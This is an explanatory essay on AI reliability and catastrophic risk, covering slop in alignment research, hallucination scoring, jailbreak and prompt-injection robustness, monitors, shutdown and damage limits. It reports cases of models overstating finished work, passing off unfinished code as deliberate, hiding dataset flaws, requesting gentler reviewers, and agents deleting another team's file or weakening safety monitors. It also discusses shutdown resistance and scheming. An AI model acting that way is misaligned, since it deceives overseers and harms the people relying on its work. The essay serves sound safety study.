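A misaligned agent can also do harm without a long plan, by doing ordinary work badly. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, a user asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. According to Faisal, the agent deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The user got the free space, so the task might have looked like a success.

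Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as involving destructive actions and 121 as severe, meaning that the harm was critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about bad experiences, so we can't tell from them how often agents cause such harm. But a single bad action is enough to cause it, and the harm could be far more serious if an agent cut corners while testing the safety of a new AI model or maintaining a power grid.

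Small harms could also add up to a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it can't recover from a further shock. Skorburg cites her comparison with climate change, which results from many emissions that each matter little on their own.

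Skorburg argues that unreliability reduces decisive risk but adds to accumulative risk. He thinks most ways of making AI reliable will involve rebuilding human work to suit it. Waymo began in parts of suburban Phoenix with new roads on a grid and predictable sunny weather, and expanded as its cars learned from real driving. An office could similarly rewrite its forms, rules and jobs so that an agent seldom meets a situation it can't handle. The office might then lack the staff or procedures to work without the agent if it later wanted to stop using it. Skorburg worries more about handing over work to AI in ways people can't easily reverse than about an AI rebellion.

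*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could weaken people's influence over governments and companies. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people lose the power to influence them by striking, resigning or refusing orders. Losing influence in one area then makes it harder to keep it in others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to change the laws that protect workers.

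This process could happen even if no AI system had goals of its own and each one did exactly what its owner asked. But it requires AI that people can depend on, because a government can't replace its tax officials with agents that regularly lose records. More reliable AI would therefore increase this risk even if it eliminated accidents.

The argument depends on whether people can keep political power after they lose economic power. Countries that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, since their governments depend less on taxpayers. Many are autocracies, but Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, has remained a democracy. This suggests that people could keep their influence if they secured it before institutions stopped depending on them. A gradual process would also leave time for new laws, though each company or government would gain from replacing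 people and might resist those laws.

### Good behaviour has to be reliable too

Unreliability can protect us only if an AI system has the wrong goals, and preventing wrong goals is partly a problem of reliability. A model may behave well in the situations its developers trained it on and badly in others. Its alignment would then lack robustness, as a driverless car does if it handles city streets well but not construction sites.

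Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) studied how far good behaviour carries over to new situations. Training older Claude models on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test using fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is very different from acting. Stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

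These results suggest that developers can make alignment more robust by choosing the right training, but the problem is far from solved. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Ordinary reliability tests might miss this weakness. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal, and the same is true of an agent whose goals go wrong only in rare situations. Such an agent could build an excellent record at work, and people might give it more authority as a result.

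The forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that a technique that works in most situations will surely fail, because AI will eventually encounter the others. If a model misbehaves in one situation in 10,000, and its copies meet a million situations a day, they will misbehave about 100 times a day. People and other copies could correct most of these failures if they were scattered. But if a new kind of instruction triggered them in every copy at once, no well-behaved copies would be left to help.

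A commenter on the post notes that some nuclear reactors have a last defence in case all others fail and the fuel melts. The floor under the core is shaped to spread the fuel into separate masses too small to sustain a chain reaction. The commenter wants AI developers to likewise assume that containment will occasionally fail and have a simple fallback ready, such as records of all large computing clusters so that people can find and disconnect the affected machines.

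## Would more reliable AI help researchers to solve alignment?

Many plans for aligning much stronger AI systems rely on AI to do a large part of the research. These plans could fail if that AI makes too many mistakes, but companies could also use an AI that makes very few mistakes to build dangerous systems sooner.

The worry about mistakes centres on "slop", AI output that looks fine at first glance but is poor or wrong. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Abram Demski discusses a scenario from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. A company builds an AI that greatly speeds up research and asks it how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The AI gives a convincing answer that doesn't work. The company can't safely test the answer, because that would mean building a superintelligence. It concludes that it has solved the problem, uses AI to make much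 stronger AI, and learns of the mistake too late or not at all.

This scenario doesn't require the first AI to have hidden goals. Wentworth thinks disaster is more likely to come from slop than from an AI that schemes against people, and Demski finds this plausible.

Demski had tried to use AI in his own mathematical work and found it useful only as a sounding board. When he asked for a proof, he got one that looked right but assumed what it was supposed to prove. Newer models made this harder to spot. Claude 3.5 was the first to fool him briefly, and he took longer to find the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1. He would have expected a weak model to write valid steps but never reach the conclusion. The models instead reached it through invalid steps, so he suspected that they favoured convincing answers over correct ones.

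He describes four weaknesses in models. They don't apply their understanding of ethics robustly, so a model that discusses morality well may fail to apply it while programming. They may use a piece of knowledge in one context but not in another. They rationalise wrong answers instead of reasoning their way to better ones. And they don't track the limits of their knowledge, which is one source of hallucinations.

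Companies that sell AI also want to fix these problems, so Demski concludes that safety and capability researchers want the same thing here, and that safety researchers should perhaps work on it and publish their findings. Many safety researchers would normally keep such work secret for fear of speeding up AI. One idea he would like to apply is logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to claims that nobody has proved yet. Some people he knows have long considered it too dangerous to give to mainstream AI developers.

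### Is slop just weakness?

One commenter objected that AI that produces slop is AI that doesn't work very well. If its ideas about safety sound good but fail, its ideas for building stronger AI should fail in the same way, so it couldn't create a superintelligence. The commenter thinks the main thing AI still needs to become dangerous is the ability to understand complicated subjects coherently and correctly. AI needs the same ability to stop producing slop, so getting less sloppy AI a day sooner would also bring dangerous AI a day sooner. On this view, alignment researchers could get less sloppy AI by waiting six months, but they would be no closer to safety.

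Suppose that AI good enough to help with alignment arrives in 24 months and makes research five times faster, and that dangerous AI arrives in 30 months. Researchers then get 24 months of ordinary work and six months at five times the speed, the equivalent of 54 months at the ordinary pace.

| | Helpful AI arrives | Dangerous AI arrives | Research done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work on slop | Month 24 | Month 30 | 54 months' worth |
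| Both arrive 3 months sooner | Month 21 | Month 27 | 51 months' worth |
| Helpful AI 3 months sooner, dangerous AI 1 month sooner | Month 21 | Month 29 | 61 months' worth |

More generally, if helpful AI makes research *m* times faster, and work on slop brings helpful AI forward by *s* months and dangerous AI forward by *d* months, then

change in research done = (*m* − 1)*s* − *md*.

When *s* and *d* are equal, the change is always −*d*, however much the AI helps, so the commenter is right that a one-for-one speed-up is a loss. Someone defending Demski's position suggested a ratio of three days to one. That would be a clear gain in this example, where the break-even ratio is 1.25, but nobody has measured the real ratio.

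The commenter added that any ability AI needs on the way to superintelligence will arrive anyway, with the same harms and benefits, so there is no reason to hurry it. Hurrying it would make sense if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, held back dangerous AI, but the commenter doubts that anything will.

### Demski's answers

Demski accepts that work on reducing slop would probably speed up AI. His first reply is that a sloppy AI can still improve AI, because a company can quickly test its proposals and discard the ones that don't work. But an idea that works today and causes trouble two generations later would pass the test. Developers can also train the AI on quick results, so it gets better at predicting them while its judgement of long-term effects stays poor. This counters the claim that a sloppy AI would be harmless, but it doesn't show how much sooner danger would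 arrive.

He also thinks that AI is becoming more persuasive faster than it is becoming more accurate. Suppose a company's AI proposes 100 solutions to alignment problems, of which ten work. If reviewers accept all the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, they end up with ten good solutions and 27 bad ones. The next model gets 20 out of 100 right, but its arguments are so persuasive that reviewers accept 60% of the bad ones. The company now relies on 20 good solutions and 48 bad ones, so it uses many more bad solutions than before even though the model is twice as accurate.

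If the model had said "I don't know" instead of giving 60 of its 80 wrong answers, reviewers would have accepted only 12 bad solutions. The commenter argued that how an AI fails to solve alignment hardly matters if people build superintelligence anyway. Some prominent people in AI already believe they know how to make it safe, without an AI having persuaded them. Demski replied that admitting ignorance is much better than making a convincing error, and that his position partly depends on this.

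Demski concedes that if the leading companies wouldn't listen to their own AI's doubts, sharing almost any insight that makes AI more capable would be a bad idea. OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that a company will sometimes stop when it sees danger. But OpenAI was reacting to incidents and test results, and it is easier to ignore an AI saying it can't solve a problem than an AI breaking into another company.

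Demski compares making AI more reliable to giving magic shoes to a reckless teenager who keeps running near cliffs. The shoes make him faster, but also improve his reactions and wisdom. Without them, he might remain an adolescent for longer and be less likely to reach adulthood. Another commenter thought time was too precious to give up for these improvements. The analogy also depends on the shoes improving his wisdom enough to make up for the extra speed, which is the point in dispute.

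This argument depends on slop being the main danger. Demski says work on reducing slop shouldn't greatly increase the chance of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. But if the AI is scheming, better reasoning would help it deceive the researchers.

### Teaching models to doubt themselves

Better metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking, might help remedy slop. A good researcher double-checks surprising results, keeps track of which conclusions depend on which assumptions, and asks whether she believes something because she wants to. People do much of this automatically and seldom write it down, which may be why models have learned less of it from text.

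In 2025, Kargupta and colleagues compared people's spoken reasoning with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent much more time thinking about how to think. The models could do this, but often didn't when it would have helped, and they sometimes checked the same claim repeatedly. Telling models which kind of thinking to use helped a lot in some cases, but made performance worse almost as often.

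The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* reports that both people and language models tend to be overconfident when asked for a confidence rating, and that both are only modestly good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. It suggests that part of the models' problem is a failure to communicate uncertainty. If so, developers might get more honest answers without making the models more capable, which would weaken the claim that less slop always means more capability.

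A model with good metacognition could help with alignment even without superhuman insight. It could read several hundred papers, work out which arguments answer which objections, and summarize for a policymaker what researchers agree on. It might also behave more consistently, because it could first check whether cheating on a test fits its instructions.

But businesses would pay for the same skills, and a misaligned model could use them to pursue the wrong goal more steadily. Developers might also focus on improving metacognition where correct answers earn money, as in programming. Training that rewards models for pleasing people could leave them just as inclined to agree with a researcher's favourite theory.

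### Proofs that a computer can check

Demski's complaint about false proofs is the easiest part of his argument to test. OpenAI similarly warned that GPT-5 could produce plausible-looking but wrong proofs and citations. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, and computers have checked many of the proofs.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument.

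Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that isn't the model's error rate, because people may find more mistakes. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checkable version might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with code for such a check, which leaves roughly 400 without it. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on about 9% of them. The published papers don't show how often the model wrote convincing false proofs for the other problems.

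Both sides can claim some support from this. Proofs became much more trustworthy as models became more capable, as the commenter would expect if slop is just a lack of capability. But this happened in a field where a computer can reject a bad proof, however persuasive it looks. In 2025 a colleague of Demski's predicted that models would keep writing subtly flawed proofs until only a team of mathematicians could find the flaws. Demski was largely right about mathematics when he replied that he could ask the model for a version that a computer could check, and count it as a failure if the model couldn't produce one.

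Some alignment research is mathematical and should benefit directly from more reliable AI. Demski studies when one agent can justifiably trust another, which matters if an AI will modify itself or people will rely on it. He thought models could already help with this work if they stopped making up proofs.

A proof-checking program can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but not that these describe the real world. A researcher might prove that an AI will never take any action on a list of forbidden ones, yet an action missing from the list could still cause a disaster. An AI that writes flawless proofs could still choose a poor definition of safety and present the result as a solution.

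### Models that oversell their work

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, April 2026) describes how models behave when no such program can check their work. Greenblatt found that they often overstated what they had done, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't, especially on large, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. He thinks models' ability to make their work look good is improving faster than their ability to make it good, which is close to Demski's claim about persuasiveness.

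Greenblatt once asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that its parts could run without waiting for each other and users could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its summary, the model presented the leftover code as a deliberate choice to keep the program compatible with older software. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it answered that it hadn't.

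In another case, models built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions revealed one of the intermediate steps. When asked to show some of the data, the model presented a neatly formatted sample and didn't mention the problem. It identified the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

These cases are evidence that slop doesn't come only from a lack of ability, because the model could recognise the problem but didn't mention it unprompted. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't judge it, and Greenblatt says many of his examples could be partly failures of ability. He suspects the main cause is training in which graders rewarded the appearance of success on work that was hard to check.

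If he is right, slop makes safety research more dangerous in another way. A company that gets only half of a model's potential may turn to a stronger model for the same research, and so take on the stronger model's risks without getting its full benefit. Making the weaker model more honest about its work could be safer, even though companies could also use the more honest model to speed up AI development.

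Having a second AI review the work only partly solves the problem. Greenblatt found that reviewers usually described simple cases fairly. In harder cases, they sometimes believed misleading write-ups, occasionally even after he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. When a model chose the instructions for its own reviewer, it sometimes requested a gentler review. He estimated that the checks he tailored to his own projects solved about 80% of one part of the problem and about 50% of a related part.

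His account rests mainly on his own experience of pushing two models to their limits, and those models are no longer the best. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much rarer within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty. The low cheating rates Gray Swan found for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 suggest that some of this improvement has already happened. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding it, as is the case for many of the most important alignment questions.

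### From checkable work to alignment

OpenAI has measured how well its agents do on its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated these success rates without human help:

| Work | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
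| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise may not come entirely from better agents. The gap between 79% and 25% matters more for alignment. Programmers can run and test code, so a lack of ways to check it can't be the only reason agents write it poorly. If success at one kind of engineering is such a poor predictor of success at another in the same company, it is weak evidence that agents can answer questions that no experiment can yet settle.

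The agents are also helping to build stronger AI. In September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped the industry would slow down, just as the company was describing how AI sped up its research. OpenAI's tally of its work on safety and alignment also rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked. EconoTimes attributes this partly to new staff and to the attack on Hugging Face, so the rise doesn't measure how much AI helped.

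A sloppy agent can also do damage in more ways when it works on safety. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If an agent breaks a payment system, customers will soon complain, but a company may not notice that its monitoring has become less sensitive until the monitoring misses something.

Whether reliability carries over to safety research may depend on how developers achieve it. Greenblatt considers three possibilities. If companies collect better training data for AI engineering tasks that are fairly easy to check, safety research may gain little except in the parts that resemble engineering. If they find ways for AI to help people grade work that is harder to check, some safety research will benefit, but probably not enough to let AI run it alone. If they find training methods that improve all kinds of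 work, that could solve most of the problem, provided the AI isn't scheming.

Commercial pressure mostly favours making AI reliable at ordinary work such as programming. Customers want working software and will soon complain if they don't get it, while few will pay to learn how people should control a superintelligence. Greenblatt therefore advises safety researchers to concentrate on the questions whose answers are hardest to check, and to leave ordinary programming errors to the companies. This would also make it less likely that the researchers' work mainly speeds up AI development.

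Partial progress could even make slop more dangerous. Demski describes a model's abilities as a plateau with cliffs at the edges. People test the tasks that are easy to test, see the model do them superbly, and assume it does tasks just outside that range equally well. He watched a developer call a new programming tool magic after a few simple examples, then lose almost all enthusiasm within hours. With a better tool, the disappointment might take months or years. An AI company that had seen its model prove famous theorems and finish a day's programming without a mistake would have good reasons to trust it, and might extend that trust to its views on alignment.

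Epoch AI found that recent models struggle to pick out the key findings in research, which suggests that their reliability still drops sharply on tasks close to ordinary office work. A company could look for a similar drop in alignment research by giving a model questions that experts have recently settled after long disagreement, but whose answers haven't been published, and checking how often it is right and whether it admits doubt when it is wrong. It could also give the model flawed safety proposals and see whether it finds the flaws unprompted. Such tests would be expensive, because experts would have to write new ones whenever the answers leaked into training data. They would also cover only questions that people have settled, and people haven't yet settled whether an alignment method will work on an AI much more capable than its designers.

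## Which kinds of reliability work lower risk the most?

Greenblatt's advice that safety researchers leave ordinary programming errors to the companies applies an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. Bostrom argued that people can rarely stop a feasible and profitable technology, but can often influence which technologies come first. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He called this differential technological development, which many people now shorten to differential progress.

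*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds of technology worth developing faster. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology itself less harmful, defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. In AI, these might be, respectively, an agent that resists manipulation, software that detects attacks by other people's agents, and a narrow program that does a job people would otherwise give to a general-purpose agent. Making an agent better at long jobs doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, because it helps with harmful jobs too.

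*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that initially spends 50% of its computing power on making models more capable, 45% on serving customers and 5% on safety research. In one scenario, this split gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the chance to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. Customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have had during the period. The percentages follow from assumed levels of danger, so they aren't forecasts. A more general result is that a regulator loses little by fixing how the lab divides its computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability.

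### Two tests for a safety method

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a test for such side effects. A researcher measures how much a method improves a safety score and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. If both rise, the effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more capable model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage.

A method should also improve safety more than ordinary progress would have. For example, more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting images unlike any in their training data. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve this ability without simply making the classifier more accurate.

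By this test, truthfulness is too broad a goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into accuracy, calibration and honesty, where an honest model asserts only what it believes. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

The test measures a method's effect on a model, but not how people respond to the method. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking adds nothing to a model's capability, so it passes. But if the filter leads a company to release a model it was holding back, the public gets a more dangerous model with an imperfect filter.

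Trammell's criteria address the risk compensation he modelled. He prefers work that developers will be slow to offset, and work that protects systems already due for release without making it much safer to release stronger ones. He also favours methods that work better than developers think, and policies that improve safety while capping capability. He acknowledges other reasons to work on the safety of the strongest systems.

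### Fewer hallucinations

A model can hallucinate less because it knows more or because it admits more often that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models so rarely admit ignorance.

Some errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, and some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that the model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

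Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday does better by guessing, which has a one in 365 chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers who choose the model with the best score will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

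They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6.

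OpenAI, where Kalai works, illustrated the problem with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row shows the models' results with the three-point penalty.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score per 100 questions with the penalty | −201 | −56 |

The older model looks slightly better on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors. The newer model is far ahead with the penalty, but it would have scored higher by declining every question.

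Later models seem to have made uneven progress. Rabanser and colleagues, who didn't count hallucinations, found that newer agents were better calibrated. But to withhold its wrong answers, an agent also has to distinguish them from its right ones. That ability hadn't improved on GAIA and was slightly worse on harder tasks, where people most need a warning.

Reducing hallucination could lead people to delegate much more to AI, since unreliability was the most common concern in Anthropic's survey of Claude users. Admitting ignorance would increase delegation less than knowing more would, because the agent hands the hard cases back to a person. Reducing hallucination would prevent severe harm mainly where someone acts on an AI's claim and can't check it in time, as with a warning of a missile attack or an answer to an alignment question. For such uses, developers could set the confidence threshold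 *t* at 99.9%, which would deduct 999 points for an error. But a model would then have to distinguish 99.9% confidence from 99%, and a misaligned model might know the answer and lie.

### Resistance to attack

Robustness to deliberate attacks is more directly relevant to severe harm than robustness to misspelled requests or broken tools. These attacks include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or email that an agent will read.

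Robustness to attack is also less closely tied to capability. In a 2022 post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, Hendrycks and a co-author observed that greater capability barely improved robustness to attack, and that most methods for improving robustness didn't increase capability. Training image classifiers to resist attacks made them much less accurate on ordinary images. The exception was training language models on misleading examples written by people, which seemed to make them more capable in general. These observations are about much weaker models than today's.

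An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is as follows:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

A company that cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 10% to 1% could truthfully announce a tenfold improvement and might release a stronger model because of it, but a patient attacker would probably still succeed. The next two tenfold improvements, to 0.1% and then 0.01%, would do much more for safety, so partial robustness is an especially bad reason to release a dangerous model. Blocking an account after a few suspicious attempts might help more than another tenfold improvement in the model, if attackers can't easily open new accounts.

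Jailbreak defences mostly affect which models a company is willing to release, while defences against prompt injection could lead users to delegate much more. If an email can take control of an agent, a sensible company won't let that agent both read strangers' emails and make payments. A company that trusted its defence might allow both, and if the defence then failed, the attacker would control an agent with access to the company's money.

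Robust monitors are more likely to lower risk. Hendrycks and his co-author point out that when one AI system tries to get a high score from another, it can exploit any flaw in the system that scores it. A monitor that is hard to fool protects people from both misaligned agents and criminals, and it doesn't make the agents it watches more capable. It could still encourage people to delegate more, but they would at least be relying on a check that works even when something is trying to fool it.

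### The same result every time

For a given level of capability, consistency is probably the part of reliability that most increases how much people delegate to AI. If an agent reliably completed every job it now completes only sometimes, many companies could stop having a person check its work.

Consistency can help people find dangerous behaviour. Suppose an agent would delete its own activity logs in one particular situation. If it did so every time, a tester who recreated that situation would see it in one run. If it did so 1% of the time, ten runs would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. But if the testers never thought of that situation, the consistent agent would be 100 times as likely to delete the logs when the situation arose in real use.

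Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. They note that this makes it harder to check whether an agent followed the required process. Order can also determine whether a mistake is recoverable. For example, if an agent damages a database before backing it up, the backup can't be used to undo the damage. Making agents follow a fixed order in the few procedures where order matters would provide much of the safety benefit of making them consistent at everything, while increasing delegation less.

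Making models more consistent in general has mixed effects on severe harm. It reduces accidents on tasks people have tested, but copies of a very consistent model are more likely to fail together, and a misaligned model would pursue its goal more steadily. Because consistency also makes AI much easier to sell, improving it is a poor choice of work for someone whose main aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

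### Limits on the damage

Engineers can also reduce the harm from a failure without making it less likely. Suppose a company's AI agent issues refunds averaging $40 to its 50,000 customers. If the agent has unlimited access, a malfunction that refunded every customer could cost $2 million. If the payment system limits it to $500 a day and someone checks the accounts every three days, it can lose at most $1,500. This holds whether the agent made a mistake, fell for a scam or had the wrong goal.

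In security engineering, least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions it needs for its task. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account. They want separate software to enforce the limits so that the agent can't waive them. They also cite experiments in which some hierarchies of agents exceeded their permissions more often as work passed through more levels, even though they completed more of it. An agent that hands work to another should therefore pass on fewer permissions than it has.

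Making actions reversible also limits damage. If a database keeps deleted records for 30 days, people can restore what an AI system deletes by mistake, and a one-day delay on large payments gives people time to cancel them. But nobody can recall leaked data or a launched missile, so for some actions the only effective limit is to deny the system permission to take them.

Limits on each agent can still allow large total losses, however. If 10,000 companies used the same refund agent and it malfunctioned everywhere at once, they could together lose $15 million despite their caps. A limit that prevents a large accident at one company may therefore do little to contain simultaneous failures across an economy, unless someone can also stop all the copies.

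That requires AI systems to accept shutdown. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a central system in the company's research environment can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is fast by human standards, but 1,000 agents each taking one action a second could take another 35,000 actions in that time. Someone also has to notice the problem and give the order, though OpenAI's monitoring automatically stops a training job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

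A model that tries to avoid shutdown could make such a system much less useful. Hendrycks and his co-author recommend training models to be averse to power, so that they don't acquire more of it than a task requires. This would make them easier to shut down and correct. It would also tend to make them less capable, because it rules out some ways of reaching a goal. The training therefore clearly passes Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, but the loss of capability also makes it harder to get adopted. Hendrycks and his co-author ask what military would want a less power-seeking system unless its rivals agreed to the same restriction. They also mention the objection that power is so useful for almost any goal that training can't remove the tendency to seek it.

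Limiting the damage an agent can do does lead people to delegate more to it. Anthropic could stop asking most Claude Code users to approve each action because an automated check blocked the most dangerous ones. But the agent still works within limits, and the worst possible outcome becomes more severe only if someone loosens them. Limits on agents already in use therefore seem to reduce severe harm the most for each increase in delegation.

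The case for containing models during training is less clear. Containment protects against some of the most serious failures, but it fits Trammell's criteria badly because the models it makes safer are the ones a developer might otherwise hold back. OpenAI did this until it had improved its containment.

### Work that companies would do anyway

An outside researcher's contribution also depends on what would have happened without it. If a company would have developed the same method later, the researcher has only brought it forward, and

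harm prevented = harm per month × share the method prevents × months gained.

Suppose hallucinations and runaway agents cause equal harm each month. One researcher halves hallucinations three months before a company would have done so, which prevents 1.5 months' worth of harm. Another finds a way to prevent only 10% of the harm from runaway agents, but nobody else would have found it for five years. That prevents six months' worth of harm, four times as much.

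Companies have strong reasons to reduce hallucinations and make agents consistent, because customers notice when they don't. They have less reason to prevent harm that falls on other people or is too rare to affect sales. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect researchers to neglect these problems, along with those that mostly concern the distant future or that few people take seriously.

Not all hallucination research is commercial, though. A company that teaches its model to decline hard questions may fall behind on public benchmarks that reward guessing, so each company has some reason to wait for the others. An outside group that got the main benchmarks to penalise errors could improve every company's incentives at once. That might achieve more than another method for making one model accurate.

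The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks that much alignment work has the same problem as commercial reliability work, because it speeds up AI development. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he argued that practical alignment work does this by making AI systems more attractive to customers and investors and more acceptable to governments. He has since argued that even a perfectly obedient AI could be disastrous, because it could help people discover extremely destructive technologies.

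His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. This technique turned models that continued text into assistants that follow instructions, and helped make ChatGPT a success. Trammell suggests that it may have led some labs to release more capable models than they otherwise would have. Hendrycks and Mazeika have a similar concern about training on human preferences, since users prefer smarter models.

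Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He saw RLHF as the simplest plausible way to align a model, and thought researchers had to get it working before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise an AI whose work people can't judge. He also thought it had sped up AI only slightly, because companies would soon have found some other way to make their models useful. He argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what models could do, and that progress would have been more sudden once they found out.

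Christiano's claim that companies would have done something similar anyway is plausible. But if his research brought useful assistants forward by only a few months, and so did little to speed up AI, it also brought the technique's safety benefits forward by only a few months. His strongest defence is therefore that the research gave safety researchers a foundation that companies wouldn't have built for them. Researchers who use the same defence for work on consistency or hallucinations should be able to name the safety research that depends on that work.

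### What experts would fund

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about where extra effort would help. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, 53 responded. For each area they knew, respondents rated from 1 to 5 whether solving it would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). They also rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. The survey ranked the 76 areas with enough responses by the product of the two average ratings.

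| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Secure computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Measuring models' uncertainty | 3.75 | 3.75 | 35 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 51 |
| Stopping models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
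| Robustness to small malicious changes in inputs | 3.25 | 3.00 | 65 |

Access control has the highest importance score in the table, which supports the case for limiting damage. It still ranks low because of doubts that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues think it needs a larger programme over several years. The low rank of jailbreak defences is harder to explain, given their importance for preventing misuse.

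But only four people rated jailbreak defences. If one of them had rated the area one point higher on both questions, it would have risen from 51st to about 37th. The respondents answered between December 2024 and March 2025, before companies had given agents as much access to email, code and payments as they have now.

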